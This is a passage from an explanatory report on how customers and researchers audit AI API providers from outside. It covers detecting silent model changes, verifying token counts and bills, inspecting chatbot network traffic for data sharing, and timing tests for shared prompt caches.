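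A one-token prompt is enough because retraining or rounding normally changes weights throughout a model, which affects its replies to almost any prompt. Prompts of about 33 tokens improved the results by only about one percentage point.

Chauvin and colleagues compared three methods on their 290 altered versions of small models, with ten samples per prompt from each side. The AUC here is the chance that an altered model gets a higher score than an unaltered one.

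| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly monitoring per year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and on sending each prompt once an hour, so collecting ten samples would take ten hours. Logprob tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning or the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights. Model Equality Testing met the same standard for detecting removed weights only when half of them were gone. All three methods performed poorly at detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the model much less.

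Cai and colleagues had been more pessimistic about logprobs. They compared logprobs across different software and two kinds of Nvidia chip, and found that the values were unstable within the first few tokens even under controlled conditions. They expected more instability in real services, which process many customers' requests together. They considered logprobs the strongest software-based evidence available, but not accurate enough.

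Averaging over repeated requests reduces the part of this instability that varies from one request to the next. Suppose a token's logprob has a standard deviation of 0.05 across identical requests, and an update shifts its mean by 0.03. If we compare one request before the update with one after, noise alone gives the difference a standard deviation of 0.07, which hides the shift. If we instead compare averages of 100 requests from each side, that standard deviation falls to 0.007, and the shift is more than four times as large.

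A constant offset, such as one caused by different chips, does not average out, so extra requests make a false alarm more likely, as in the coin-flip test. Chauvin and colleagues avoid this by comparing an endpoint with itself over time, but the problem returns if the host replaces its chips or starts sending more requests to one data centre than another. They still consider such changes worth reporting, because the changes can affect a researcher's results. A customer who wants to know whether the host has broken a promise about the model needs further evidence.

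### What hourly monitoring found

Chauvin and colleagues applied the method to 189 endpoints at ten providers for more than four months in 2025, collecting over 1.7 million responses. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints.

| Provider | Endpoints | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 18 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
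| Crusoe | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 36 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 71 | 11 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, partly because most of the endpoints served them, but the rates also differed. OpenAI, xAI and Azure together had three changes in 11.3 years of combined observation, while the other seven providers had 34 in 31.5 years, about four times the rate.

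The monitoring was far less sensitive than the laboratory trials. To avoid false alarms, Chauvin and colleagues compared adjacent windows of 24 hourly samples and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that a typical token's probability has risen or fallen by a factor of about 2.7. Many of the small changes detected in the laboratory would produce an S far below 1.0, so the 37 changes reported may be a considerable undercount.

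No provider confirmed any of the suspected changes. When Chauvin and colleagues asked about some earlier ones, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 changes may have been trivial. On a Chutes endpoint, the token names changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a change in how the software splits text.

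Providers can also make this monitoring harder without meaning to. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models stopped accepting requests made through OpenRouter for fewer than 16 tokens of output, although OpenAI's own service still accepted them. Most endpoints don't return logprobs.

### Prompts on which two tokens tie

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) uses carefully chosen prompts instead of logprobs. Its method, B3IT, looks for "border inputs", prompts on which two or more tokens tie for the highest logit.

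A low temperature makes such prompts extremely sensitive. Suppose token A and one other token share almost all the probability, and an update raises A's logit by 0.01. The table shows A's probability before and after the update.

| Temperature | A and its rival tied | A ahead by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.2% | 73.1% → 73.3% |
| 0.1 | 50% → 52.5% | over 99.99% both times |
| 0.01 | 50% → 73.1% | over 99.99% both times |
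| 0.001 | 50% → over 99.99% | over 99.99% both times |

If the tokens were tied, a tiny update is enough to make the model choose A nearly every time. If A was already ahead, the model goes on choosing A and the update leaves no trace. With two tokens, the formula for the strength of the signal relative to the noise reduces to

SNR² = p(1 − p) (g / T)²

where p is A's probability, g is how strongly the update moves the gap between the two logits, and T is the temperature. For tied tokens, p(1 − p) is always ¼, so the ratio grows without limit as T approaches zero. When one token leads, p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than 1/T² grows, and the ratio falls to zero. Chauvin and colleagues prove the same result for any number of tokens and for almost every possible direction of change in the weights.

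Exact ties are common because computers round the logits and because varying batch sizes shift them slightly. Without these effects, ties would almost never happen. B3IT therefore depends on the same instability that makes exact comparison impossible. An endpoint that used the deterministic software described earlier would presumably give the same answer to a prompt every time at temperature zero, so the search would find nothing. The method also needs a working temperature setting, which some newer proprietary models no longer offer.

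To find border inputs, the auditor sends random one-token prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps any that produce more than one answer. If a prompt produces two answers equally often, there is a 75% chance that both will appear in three tries. The auditor then picks five of the kept prompts and sends each one 50 times to measure how often each answer normally appears. In later checks, the auditor sends each prompt only three more times and measures the distance between each answer's new share and its old one. If a prompt used to produce two answers equally often and now produces the same one all three times, the distance is 0.5.

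In laboratory trials on nine small models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. Model Equality Testing, adapted to run at temperature zero, reached 0.61 at a similar cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT performed nearly as well as logprob tracking without using logprobs.

Chauvin and colleagues then searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. They found at least one on 73% of the endpoints after 1,000 prompts, and on 76% after 2,000. Including models that answer only after some paid reasoning raised the figure to 78%. On two endpoints the search could not work because the service hid the model's reasoning, including the first token. The sample left out free endpoints and those costing more than 50 cents per million tokens on average, so it provides little evidence about the most expensive proprietary models.

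They had already monitored a separate group of 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. Eight showed a lasting change, meaning the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the logprob study. However, the period was short, and the two studies used different endpoints and thresholds.

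One of the eight changes has a documented cause. According to Together AI's public change log, the company began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, a different model with twice as many parameters, on 29 January 2026. B3IT had detected a real replacement, but the host had announced it. Two more changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together had redirected requests for that model to a newer version on 23 January, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest that the other two hosts may have done the same.

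### Unstable endpoints and innocent causes

Leshin and colleagues' monitor also flagged a change at the host Parasail in December 2025. Parasail confirmed the change, explaining that a machine had failed and the company had moved to a different hardware supplier. The customer's model presumably stayed the same.

The monitor compares each new batch of answers with a baseline and adds up the evidence over successive checks. Its statistical method limits false alarms however long the monitoring lasts. Once the evidence passes a threshold, the latest batch becomes the new baseline. In controlled trials, the monitor detected changes of model family, version, serving software and precision at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

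In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues found that Moonshot's own endpoint for K2-0905 was completely stable, while nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint triggered an alarm. Yet in Moonshot's tests that month, DeepInfra passed the check on tool-call decisions and got the format right every time. Its answers may have varied because it spread requests over different machines. An endpoint can be too unstable for an exact experiment and still do a customer's task well.

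### Anthropic's faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes in unusual detail the three infrastructure faults that affected Claude in August and September 2025.

From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August sent many more requests to those servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The error affected at most 0.18% of requests made through Amazon and under 0.0004% of those made through Google.

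The second fault began on 25 August. A wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context, so a user who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the middle of the answer.

The third fault came from a mismatch in precision. Claude computed the probabilities of possible next tokens in 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. Different parts of the calculation could then identify different tokens as the most likely, and the top token was sometimes dropped from the list. Engineers had worked around the problem in December 2024. In late August 2025, they deployed what they believed was a proper fix and removed the workaround, which exposed another bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. This bug appeared only with certain batch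 sizes and configurations, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A customer could not have detected this fault by confirming that the weights and number format had stayed the same.

Anthropic's own tests missed the three faults at first, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still gets the final answer right. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late that month.

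Outside monitors would also have struggled to detect the error. Anthropic's service did not return logprobs, so they could not have used tests that need them. A daily B3IT check of 15 requests would have had only an 11% chance of including a misrouted request while the error affected 0.8% of traffic. At the 16% peak, it would probably have included two or three, too few to push the average distance past 0.5. If the errors had been spread randomly across requests, a batch of 800 would have included about six at first and 128 at the peak. But follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first, so one auditor might have got mostly bad answers and another none.

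Anthropic states that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and attributes the decline to the bugs alone. An auditor who had caught the decline in August could have dated it and estimated its size, but could not have told from the answers whether the company had routed those requests to the wrong servers by accident or on purpose.

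## Checking token counts and bills

A provider can serve the right model and still charge for more tokens than the model processed. Customers can test a bill because it is a published price multiplied by a token count, but this is difficult because the provider counts the tokens.

Suppose a reasoning model gives a visible answer of 300 tokens, and the usage record lists 4,000 output tokens. The provider bills the other 3,700 as hidden reasoning. At $10 per million output tokens, the output costs 4 cents, but the customer can count only the visible text, which accounts for 0.3 cents. If the model had written only 1,700 hidden tokens, the correct charge would be 2 cents, and the customer would see the same answer.

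These proportions are realistic. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a usage record from OpenAI's o4-mini in which 2,624 of the 2,950 output tokens were hidden reasoning. The paper also quotes documentation in which OpenAI and Google state that they bill for reasoning, so charging for hidden tokens is consistent with what they tell customers, provided the count is correct.

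### Counting the visible text

A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens. An open-weight model's tokenizer is public, so a customer can run it on an answer and compare the result with the bill. If the tokenizer finds 300 tokens and the provider reports 390 for the visible text, the customer has good reason to complain. A difference of one or two tokens is weaker evidence of a wrong count, because the same text can be split in several ways. If a vocabulary contains "sun", "flower" and "sunflower", the word "sunflower" can be one token or two. The tokenizer always splits the word the same way, but a model that writes token by token may produce either split. A provider could therefore report two tokens when the model wrote one, and the customer could not tell from the text.

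Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, designed a statistical test for this kind of overcharging. For each answer, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write exactly that text. To do so, the auditor makes the model write the text again several times, blocks every token that would change it, and weights the results to correct for the blocking. The evidence from answer *i* is

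Eᵢ = reported count − estimated average count

If the provider is honest, E averages zero. The auditor starts with a score of M₀ = 1 and updates it after every answer:

Mᵢ = Mᵢ₋₁ × (1 + λEᵢ)

The number λ sets how much each answer affects the score, and it must be small enough that the score can't become negative. The auditor flags the provider if M ever exceeds 1/α, which is 20 for a false-alarm rate of 5%.

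The score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the provider is overcharging. If the provider is honest, the game is fair (mathematicians call such a process a martingale), and a gambler who can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. This limit holds however many answers the auditor checks, which was not true of the coin-flip test.

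For a small Llama model, the researchers set λ to 0.07. If the provider added two tokens to every answer and nothing else varied, M would grow by 14% with each answer and pass 20 at the 23rd. With one extra token per answer, it would take 45 answers. Real evidence is noisier, and the test needed up to about 70 answers to catch simulated providers that added roughly one to three tokens per answer. It raised no false alarms in 450 audits of simulated honest providers, each up to 100 answers long.

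The test detects overcharging that a customer with a tokenizer would probably dismiss, since three extra tokens are only 1% of a 300-token answer. But it requires the model's next-token probabilities. An outsider can get these for open-weight models, but the developer of a proprietary model would have to give the auditor access. To prove that the test eventually catches a dishonest provider, the researchers also assume that the provider misreports in the same way throughout.

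Counting tokens doesn't reveal whether a provider is making its model write longer answers, because the count is still correct. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests five ways of doing this on four open-weight models. Each made the average answer more than ten times as long, while accuracy fell by only 1.88 percentage points on average. The paper's audit relies on the fact that an answer that has already been lengthened is hard to lengthen further. The auditor sends each question twice, once unchanged and once with an addition that encourages a longer answer. A normal service's answer might grow from 200 tokens to 900, and a manipulated one's from 1,800 to 2,000.

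The audit's average detection rate was 85.1%. Its false-alarm rates stayed below 2%, even when the service had an ordinary system prompt about being helpful or safe. It flagged seven of 15 real services. But a naturally long-winded model might also fail the audit, and Chen and colleagues count any undisclosed measure that lengthens answers, even one meant to improve them. A flag therefore gives the customer a reason to ask questions but does not prove overcharging.

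### Input counts and hidden prompts

Customers know exactly what text they sent, which makes the input count easier to check than the output count. The expected count is the length of that text in tokens plus a few markers that separate the parts of a conversation. For a proprietary model, customers can send the same request to the official endpoint and use the count it returns.

Sending requests of different lengths helps to explain a surplus. If requests of 10, 100 and 1,000 tokens are counted as 510, 600 and 1,500, the most likely explanation is a hidden system prompt of 500 tokens. Counts of 15, 150 and 1,500 would instead suggest that the provider uses a different tokenizer or multiplies the count. Wang and colleagues also relied on token counts as evidence of hidden system prompts when they tested AgentProv on real endpoints.

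In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sent identical requests to 20 relays and the official services. Some relays reported many more tokens than the official services did. The table shows the largest surpluses on the knowledge questions, and the cases where a relay reported fewer tokens.

| Relay | Model | Advertised price | Median difference in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
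| R01, R11, R20 | GPT-6 Astra | Below official | about +4,380 |
| R08 | GPT-6 Astra | Below official | about +4,220 |
| R10 | Claude Opus 5 | Same as official | about +59,500 |
| R04, R15, R20 | Claude Opus 5 | Below official | −97 to −355 |

For one question, the official service counted 36 input tokens, while R01 and R20 each counted 4,416 and R11 counted 4,418. All three relays listed 4,224 of these as cached, meaning that the service could reuse work from recently processing the same text. A fixed system prompt sent with every request would produce this pattern, and the near-identical numbers suggest a common source, perhaps a shared supplier. R10's answers mentioned disabled tools, as if the relay were sending requests through a coding program with very long instructions. But a relay could also produce any of these counts by changing its accounting, and Wu and colleagues could not tell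 which explanation was correct.

Hidden prompts may also have made these relays' answers worse. All five relays with large surpluses answered knowledge questions less accurately than the official service, for at least one model, in two rounds of testing 11 to 18 days apart. In an early pilot, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 6 out of 40 to 20 out of 40 when the researchers removed an instruction about refusing. An auditor who finds a surplus and worse answers should therefore consider an added prompt before concluding that the relay swapped the model. A surplus doesn't always come with worse answers. In the second round, R08's version of GPT-6 Astra still had its surplus but was by then as accurate as the official one.

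A matching input count is weaker evidence than a surplus because the endpoint supplies the number. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) points out that a malicious gateway could easily rewrite it.

### From the count to the charge

A customer can next check whether the charge follows from the reported counts. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, calculate the expected cost of a request as

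C = (n_in − n_cached) × p_in + n_cached × p_cached + n_out × p_out

where each n is a number of tokens and each p a published price per token. Cached tokens need their own term because they usually cost less.

The formula also shows that a surplus matters most for short requests. If cached input costs a tenth of the normal price, the 36-token question above would cost as much as 36 ordinary input tokens at the official service. With 4,416 tokens, 4,224 of them cached, it would cost as much as 192 + 422, or about 614, ordinary tokens, which is 17 times as much at the same prices. The same surplus would add only about 6% to the input cost of a 10,000-token request. A relay that offers a discount can therefore still cost more than the official service for short questions, even if it saves money on long documents.

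Wu and colleagues could read account balances at six relays before and after testing. At all six, the amount deducted matched the reported tokens and listed prices to the cent. R11 was one of the six, so its customers were paying for the surplus. The researchers could not determine whether the other four relays with large surpluses also charged for theirs.

Lin and colleagues checked ten gateways with a standard 25-turn conversation. For GPT-4o, eight gateways charged what the formula predicted, one charged 7.6% too much and another charged 62.8% too much. Gaps for other models included 9.9%, 15.0% and 15.5%. These discrepancies are unusually clear because the charges don't match the gateways' own counts and prices, so finding them requires no assumptions about hidden prompts or model behaviour.

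A gap of zero is less informative. One gateway reported 365,097 output tokens where OpenAI's own service had reported 201,060, and it passed because its charge matched the higher figure. Its answers may have been 82% longer, or it may have inflated the count. Lin and colleagues also set the number of cached tokens to zero for seven of the ten gateways, which either had no separate cache price or did not apply the discount. OpenAI's service treated almost half of the input as cached. A gateway can therefore charge exactly what it advertises and still withhold a discount that customers would get by buying directly from the developer.

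### Hidden reasoning

None of these checks covers the 3,700 hidden tokens in the first example. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) distinguishes two ways to inflate such a count. A provider can report more tokens than the model wrote, or it can pad the reasoning with low-value text. Publishing the reasoning would expose false counts but would not prevent padding.

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the provider commit to the hidden reasoning without revealing all of it. The provider converts each reasoning token into a numerical fingerprint, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and keeps combining the results in pairs until a single code remains. Changing any token would change that code. The provider gives the code to a trusted auditor, who picks tokens at random and asks for their fingerprints and the intermediate codes needed to recalculate the final one. For 3,700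 tokens, each check requires 12 intermediate codes. The auditor then uses small neural networks to assess whether the sampled tokens fit the surrounding reasoning and whether that reasoning is relevant to the answer.

CoIn detected up to 94.7% of inflated samples when the provider had added three fake tokens for every real one. When only 10% of the tokens were fake, detection fell to 40.1%. The relevance checks also reject some genuine reasoning, which often includes false starts. One check wrongly rejected 12% of genuine blocks and the other 17%, although an audit samples further blocks before failing a provider. CoIn requires the provider to build the fingerprints and answer the auditor's requests, so it is not a black-box check.

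PALACE, proposed by Wang, Sun and colleagues, requires less from the provider during an audit. A language model reads the customer's prompt and the visible answer and predicts how many reasoning tokens were generated between them. In one reported setting, about 64% of its predictions were within 33% of the true number, which is too imprecise to check a single bill. If PALACE predicts 3,000 tokens and is within that margin, the true number could be anywhere from about 2,260 to 4,480. A report of 3,700 would look normal even if the provider's model had generated only 2,300. Errors can partly cancel over many requests, so the method is better suited to checking a month's total.

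PALACE is not fully black-box either, because it has to learn from examples of prompts, complete reasoning and answers, which the provider is expected to release. It was tested on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model trained on R1's outputs. Both models show their reasoning, so PALACE's accuracy on proprietary services is unknown.

Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, found that a provider could overreport token counts and still pass three audits: CoIn, PALACE and the test by Artola Velasco and colleagues. The overreporting averaged 1,469% in the most permissive case and 51% even when the customer could read all the reasoning. They attribute this to the audits' reliance on evidence from the company being audited, and argue that reliable billing needs evidence the provider does not control, such as hardware attestation.

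A relay's customer can also send the same questions to the official endpoint and compare the reported reasoning counts. The counts vary from run to run, so this takes many requests, and a consistently higher average could come from a hidden prompt or a different reasoning setting. The comparison could still show that the relay costs more than the official service for the same work. A customer of the developer's own service has no second count to compare. If the developer withholds the reasoning, the customer cannot verify how many tokens the model wrote, or whether the answer required them.

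## Inspecting network traffic and data flows

Customers can record everything their own phone or laptop sends out, which makes some claims about data handling much easier to test than a count of hidden tokens. An investigator can install a provider's app, list which companies receive data from it and what the data contain, and compare the list with the privacy policy. The recorded traffic doesn't show what happens beyond the first server, so claims about storage or training need other tests, most of which are weaker.

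### Reading one's own traffic

Apps and websites encrypt nearly all their traffic. Before an app sends anything, it checks that the server's certificate, a digital identity document, is signed by an authority the device trusts. Investigators who own the device can add themselves to its list of trusted authorities. They then route the traffic through a proxy, a program that sits between the device and the internet. When the app tries to reach a server, the proxy presents a certificate in that server's name, signed by the investigators, and the device accepts it. The proxy decrypts each request, saves a copy, re-encrypts the request and forwards it to the real server.

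In *Big Help or Big Brother?*, Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) used this method on ten AI browser assistants, which are extensions that summarise web pages and answer questions about them. They opened 20 websites with each extension, ten of them public and ten private. The private sites included a health portal and an email account. On each site they asked the extension to summarise the page and then to answer a question about its content. A label in each network request showed whether the extension's background program had sent it.

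Decrypted requests can still be hard to read, so investigators search them for values they planted themselves. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) created test accounts on 20 chatbot websites and typed "pregnancy test near me" into each. They then searched the requests for the names, email addresses and prompt in many forms, including a common encoding called base64, which turns "pregnancy" into "cHJlZ25hbmN5". Companies also turn email addresses into hashes, codes that can't easily be reversed, but an investigator who knows the address can compute its hash and search for that. The search would miss data disguised in an unfamiliar way, so finding nothing is weaker evidence than finding a match.

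### Browser assistants and their promises

Nine of the ten assistants sent requests to their own company's servers, which then passed them to a language model. Several sent the contents of medical records and student grades. Merlin also sent what the user had typed into forms, including a Social Security number on a US tax refund page, and it shared users' questions with Google Analytics. Vekaria and colleagues found no sign that any of the ten monitored users' scrolling, clicks or navigation when they weren't using the assistant.

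It can be hard to compare traffic with a provider's promise, as the Harpa browser extension shows. Harpa stated on its Chrome extension store page that "we do not collect or sell userdata", but the extension sent full page contents, including health records and private messages. Vekaria and colleagues call this a clear violation of Harpa's stated practices. However, their summary of the store's data disclosures shows that Harpa also declared that it collected personal information, browsing history and website content. Harpa had therefore made two incompatible statements, and the traffic matched one of them. The company could also argue that it had to receive a page to summarise it and that "collect" meant "keep", and inspecting traffic can't settle that argument.

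Perplexity declared that its extension collected no data. When asked for a summary, the extension sent the page's address to Perplexity's server, which then fetched the page. This protects private pages, because the server can't log in as the user, but the address still leaves the device.

Vekaria and colleagues also call collecting health records without proper consent a clear violation of HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The traffic alone can't establish that, because HIPAA mainly binds healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, and may well not cover an extension that a patient chooses to install.

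### Chatbot websites in 2026

Of the 20 chatbots that Jazlan and colleagues tested, 17 shared information with at least one outside company. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent readable text from both the prompt and the answer to Microsoft Clarity, a session replay service, which records pages so that a site's owner can see how people use them. All three companies named some outside recipients in their privacy policies but left out Clarity. This is about the strongest evidence that comparing traffic with a privacy policy can produce, because the requests contained text from the conversation. Eight of the 20 policies described only categories of recipients or purposes, so there is much less to check the traffic against.

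Seven of the chatbots offered a private or temporary chat mode. Jazlan and colleagues found no conversation content or user identity going to outside companies in that mode, even though the notices to users were mostly about storage and training, not tracking.

Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, tested 42 chatbots in May 2026, including 17 for education, health or legal advice. They found that 21 sent conversation titles to tracking companies and nine sent users' exact prompts. They traced how this happens using a modified browser that logs what every script on a page does. A chatbot typically writes a short title for each conversation, based on the prompt, and makes it the title of the web page. Tracking scripts routinely report page titles, which on a chatbot can include a summary of someone's medical problem.

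Of the 13 general chatbots that leaked conversation titles or prompts, 11 also sent the user's email address to a tracking company. For eight of them, the same company received both the email address and the titles or prompts. A legal chatbot called AI Lawyer sent the title and the email address in the same request to Meta and to ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok.

The two audits produced different results for some services. Jazlan and colleagues found no email address or prompt text going from DeepSeek's site to other companies, while Bekos and colleagues found that the site sent both the address and conversation titles to ByteDance. The site may have changed between the audits. The test design could also explain the difference, since Jazlan and colleagues sent one prompt, while Bekos and colleagues sent two and switched between the conversations, which gave the scripts more chances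 to send a title. Results also go out of date quickly. ChatGPT and Grok had both leaked titles, but their operators removed the trackers before Bekos and colleagues ran their second experiment.

### When the contents stay hidden

Some apps accept only one particular certificate and refuse the proxy's, but the investigator can usually still see which servers they contact, when, and how much data they send. *On the Security and Privacy of AI-based Mobile Health Chatbots* (2025) reports that the apps it covers encrypted their traffic but connected to many outside trackers, some for targeted advertising. Inspecting the apps' code and watching the apps run gave different lists of trackers, so both are worth doing.

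The amount of data an app sends can indicate a problem without identifying it. If a user types a 200-character question and the app uploads three megabytes, the app has sent much more than the question, perhaps a photo or a whole page. A claim that a feature works entirely on the device is easier to test. The investigator can disconnect the device from the internet and see whether the feature still works, then reconnect it and watch for uploads.

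Size and timing sometimes reveal content too. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) cite researchers who partly reconstructed encrypted answers from packet sizes. Many services send each token as soon as the model generates it. If every packet carries 100 bytes of overhead, packets of 103, 105 and 102 bytes contain tokens of three, five and two characters, and a sequence of these lengths narrows down the possible sentences.

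### DeepSeek in South Korea

South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), investigated DeepSeek's chatbot soon after it launched there in January 2025. According to IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*, investigators detected the app silently contacting ByteDance's servers, and DeepSeek then withdrew the app from Korean app stores in February.

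The PIPC announced on 24 April that DeepSeek had sent personal data to four companies in China and the United States without telling users or getting their consent (Korea JoongAng Daily, *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information*, 2025). One of the four, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, is a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance. It received the full text of users' prompts and information about their devices, networks and apps.

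A proxy could in principle have revealed that prompts were going straight from the app to Volcano Engine, but not why. DeepSeek told the PIPC that it used Volcano Engine to improve security and the user interface, and the PIPC replied that this did not require sending whole prompts. The PIPC also had DeepSeek's own documents on overseas transfers, which DeepSeek supplied during the inquiry, so its findings did not depend on traffic alone.

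DeepSeek's policy also listed users' keystroke patterns and rhythms among the data collected, but DeepSeek said that it had never gathered them and had written the clause before deciding what to collect. Traffic could support that explanation by showing that no such data left the device. Another finding was that DeepSeek used prompts for training and, until 17 March, gave users no way to opt out. An outsider could see that the app had no opt-out setting, but no traffic test could show how DeepSeek used the prompts.

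Most reports give 10 April as the date DeepSeek stopped sending prompts to Volcano Engine, but Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data* gives 10 March. Anyone who had recorded the app's traffic throughout could have told which date was right. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) reports that DeepSeek accepted the PIPC's recommendations, which included deleting the transferred prompts, and made its app available for download again on 28 April. An outsider could check that the transfers had stopped, but not that Volcano Engine had deleted its copies.

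Bekos and colleagues found that ByteDance was receiving conversation titles from DeepSeek a year later. This does not prove that DeepSeek broke its undertaking, because they tested the website from the United States, while the PIPC had investigated the service offered in South Korea.

### Beyond the first server

A list of the destinations a service sends data to can understate data sharing, because a destination may forward the data to other companies. Jazlan and colleagues found that ChatGPT sent data to an address on chatgpt.com in a format that included fields related to Datadog and Statsig, two outside analytics services. The format suggests that OpenAI's server might forward the data to those companies, but an observer can't confirm this from the traffic on the user's device.

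GPTs are customised versions of ChatGPT that can call outside services known as Actions. A proxy on the user's device doesn't capture these calls either, because they leave from OpenAI's servers. Researchers instead read each Action's written specification, which lists the data it requests, and compare it with the developer's privacy policy. Jazlan and colleagues, summarising two such studies, report that only 5.8% of Actions disclosed their data collection, and that for over 37% of GPTs the link between the data sent and the policy was broken.

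*An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) reports that OpenAI required a privacy policy for each Action but not for a GPT as a whole, and that its interface did not show users which Actions a GPT contained. Many Actions had identical policies, and in 27% of these cases the policies were identical because they were empty.

The comparison itself is a simple calculation with sets:

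undisclosed data = data collected − data described

If a developer describes only location but the Action collects location and email address, the email address is undisclosed. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) uses a different rule, which flags a GPT if it collects everything its developer describes. Taken literally, that rule would flag a GPT that collects exactly what its developer describes. It would also miss a GPT that collects email address and phone number when its developer describes location and email address.

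Investigators can also look for effects of data use. *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (2022) examined whether what people say to Amazon's speakers influences the advertisements they get. The reasoning is that if two new accounts differ only in what their users said to the speaker, and they consistently get different advertisements, somebody must have used the recordings or information derived from them.

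Vekaria and colleagues tried something similar with browser assistants. They revealed facts about an invented user, a wealthy young man from California who liked horse riding, then opened a new tab and asked the assistant about him. Four assistants got all five facts right at some point after searches revealed them. But two of them, Sider and Monica, had correctly given his age and interests before any facts were revealed, so some of their later answers may have been guesses. A third, an extension called Copilot: AI Assistant, got nothing right beforehand and everything right afterwards, which is better evidence of memory. That extension stored the whole chat history on the user's computer and sent it with each new question, so an assistant can remember a user even if the provider's server keeps nothing.

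### Timing and shared caches

Response times can reveal that a server has kept data from an earlier prompt. Caching, which lowers the price of repeated text, also speeds up the reply to the next prompt with the same opening. If customers share the cache, one customer's prompt can speed up the reply to another's.

Gu and colleagues tested for this in September and October 2024 at 17 providers. The strictest version of the test worked as follows:

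1. One account sends a prompt made up of 5,000 random letters, up to 25 times.
2. A second account, in a different organisation, sends a prompt that begins with the same 4,750 letters and times the first token of the reply.
3. The second account also times replies to entirely new random prompts.
4. The auditor collects 250 times of each type, in random order, and compares them.

The comparison uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, whose statistic is

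D = maxₜ (F_repeat(t) − F_new(t))

where F(t) is the share of replies that began within time t. If 60% of the repeated prompts but only 10% of the new ones got a reply within 0.3 seconds, D would be at least 0.5. Gu and colleagues set an extremely strict false-alarm rate of one in 100 million. With 250 times of each type, D has to reach only about 0.28 to meet it.

They detected caching at eight of the 17 providers.

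| Who shared the cache | Provider and model |
|---|---|
| All customers | OpenAI and Azure (text-embedding-3-small); Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton and Perplexity (Llama 3.1 8B); Replicate (Llama 3 8B) |
| Members of one organisation | Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku); OpenAI (GPT-4o mini) |

Anthropic and OpenAI had documented cache sharing within organisations for these two chat models, so the test confirmed their claims from outside. After Gu and colleagues reported their results privately, at least five providers made changes, and OpenAI stopped sharing the embedding model's cache among all customers. The table therefore shows how the services behaved in 2024 and can't be relied on for current ones.

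A negative result is much less informative. DeepSeek reported in its replies how many tokens came from its cache, but the timings showed no significant difference. Without those reports, an auditor might have concluded that DeepSeek had no cache. A provider could also delay cached replies so that they take as long as new ones.

Even a positive result is weak evidence of long-term storage, because a cache may hold only the model's intermediate results, and only briefly. Such a cache would break a promise to erase every trace of a prompt immediately, but not a promise to keep no logs. A shared cache poses a limited privacy risk. Somebody who guesses the opening of another customer's prompt could check the guess, but Gu and colleagues could not reconstruct unknown prompts. They could not reliably detect a single extra matching token, and each guess was itself cached, which spoiled repeat measurements.

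### Planted markers and training-data tests

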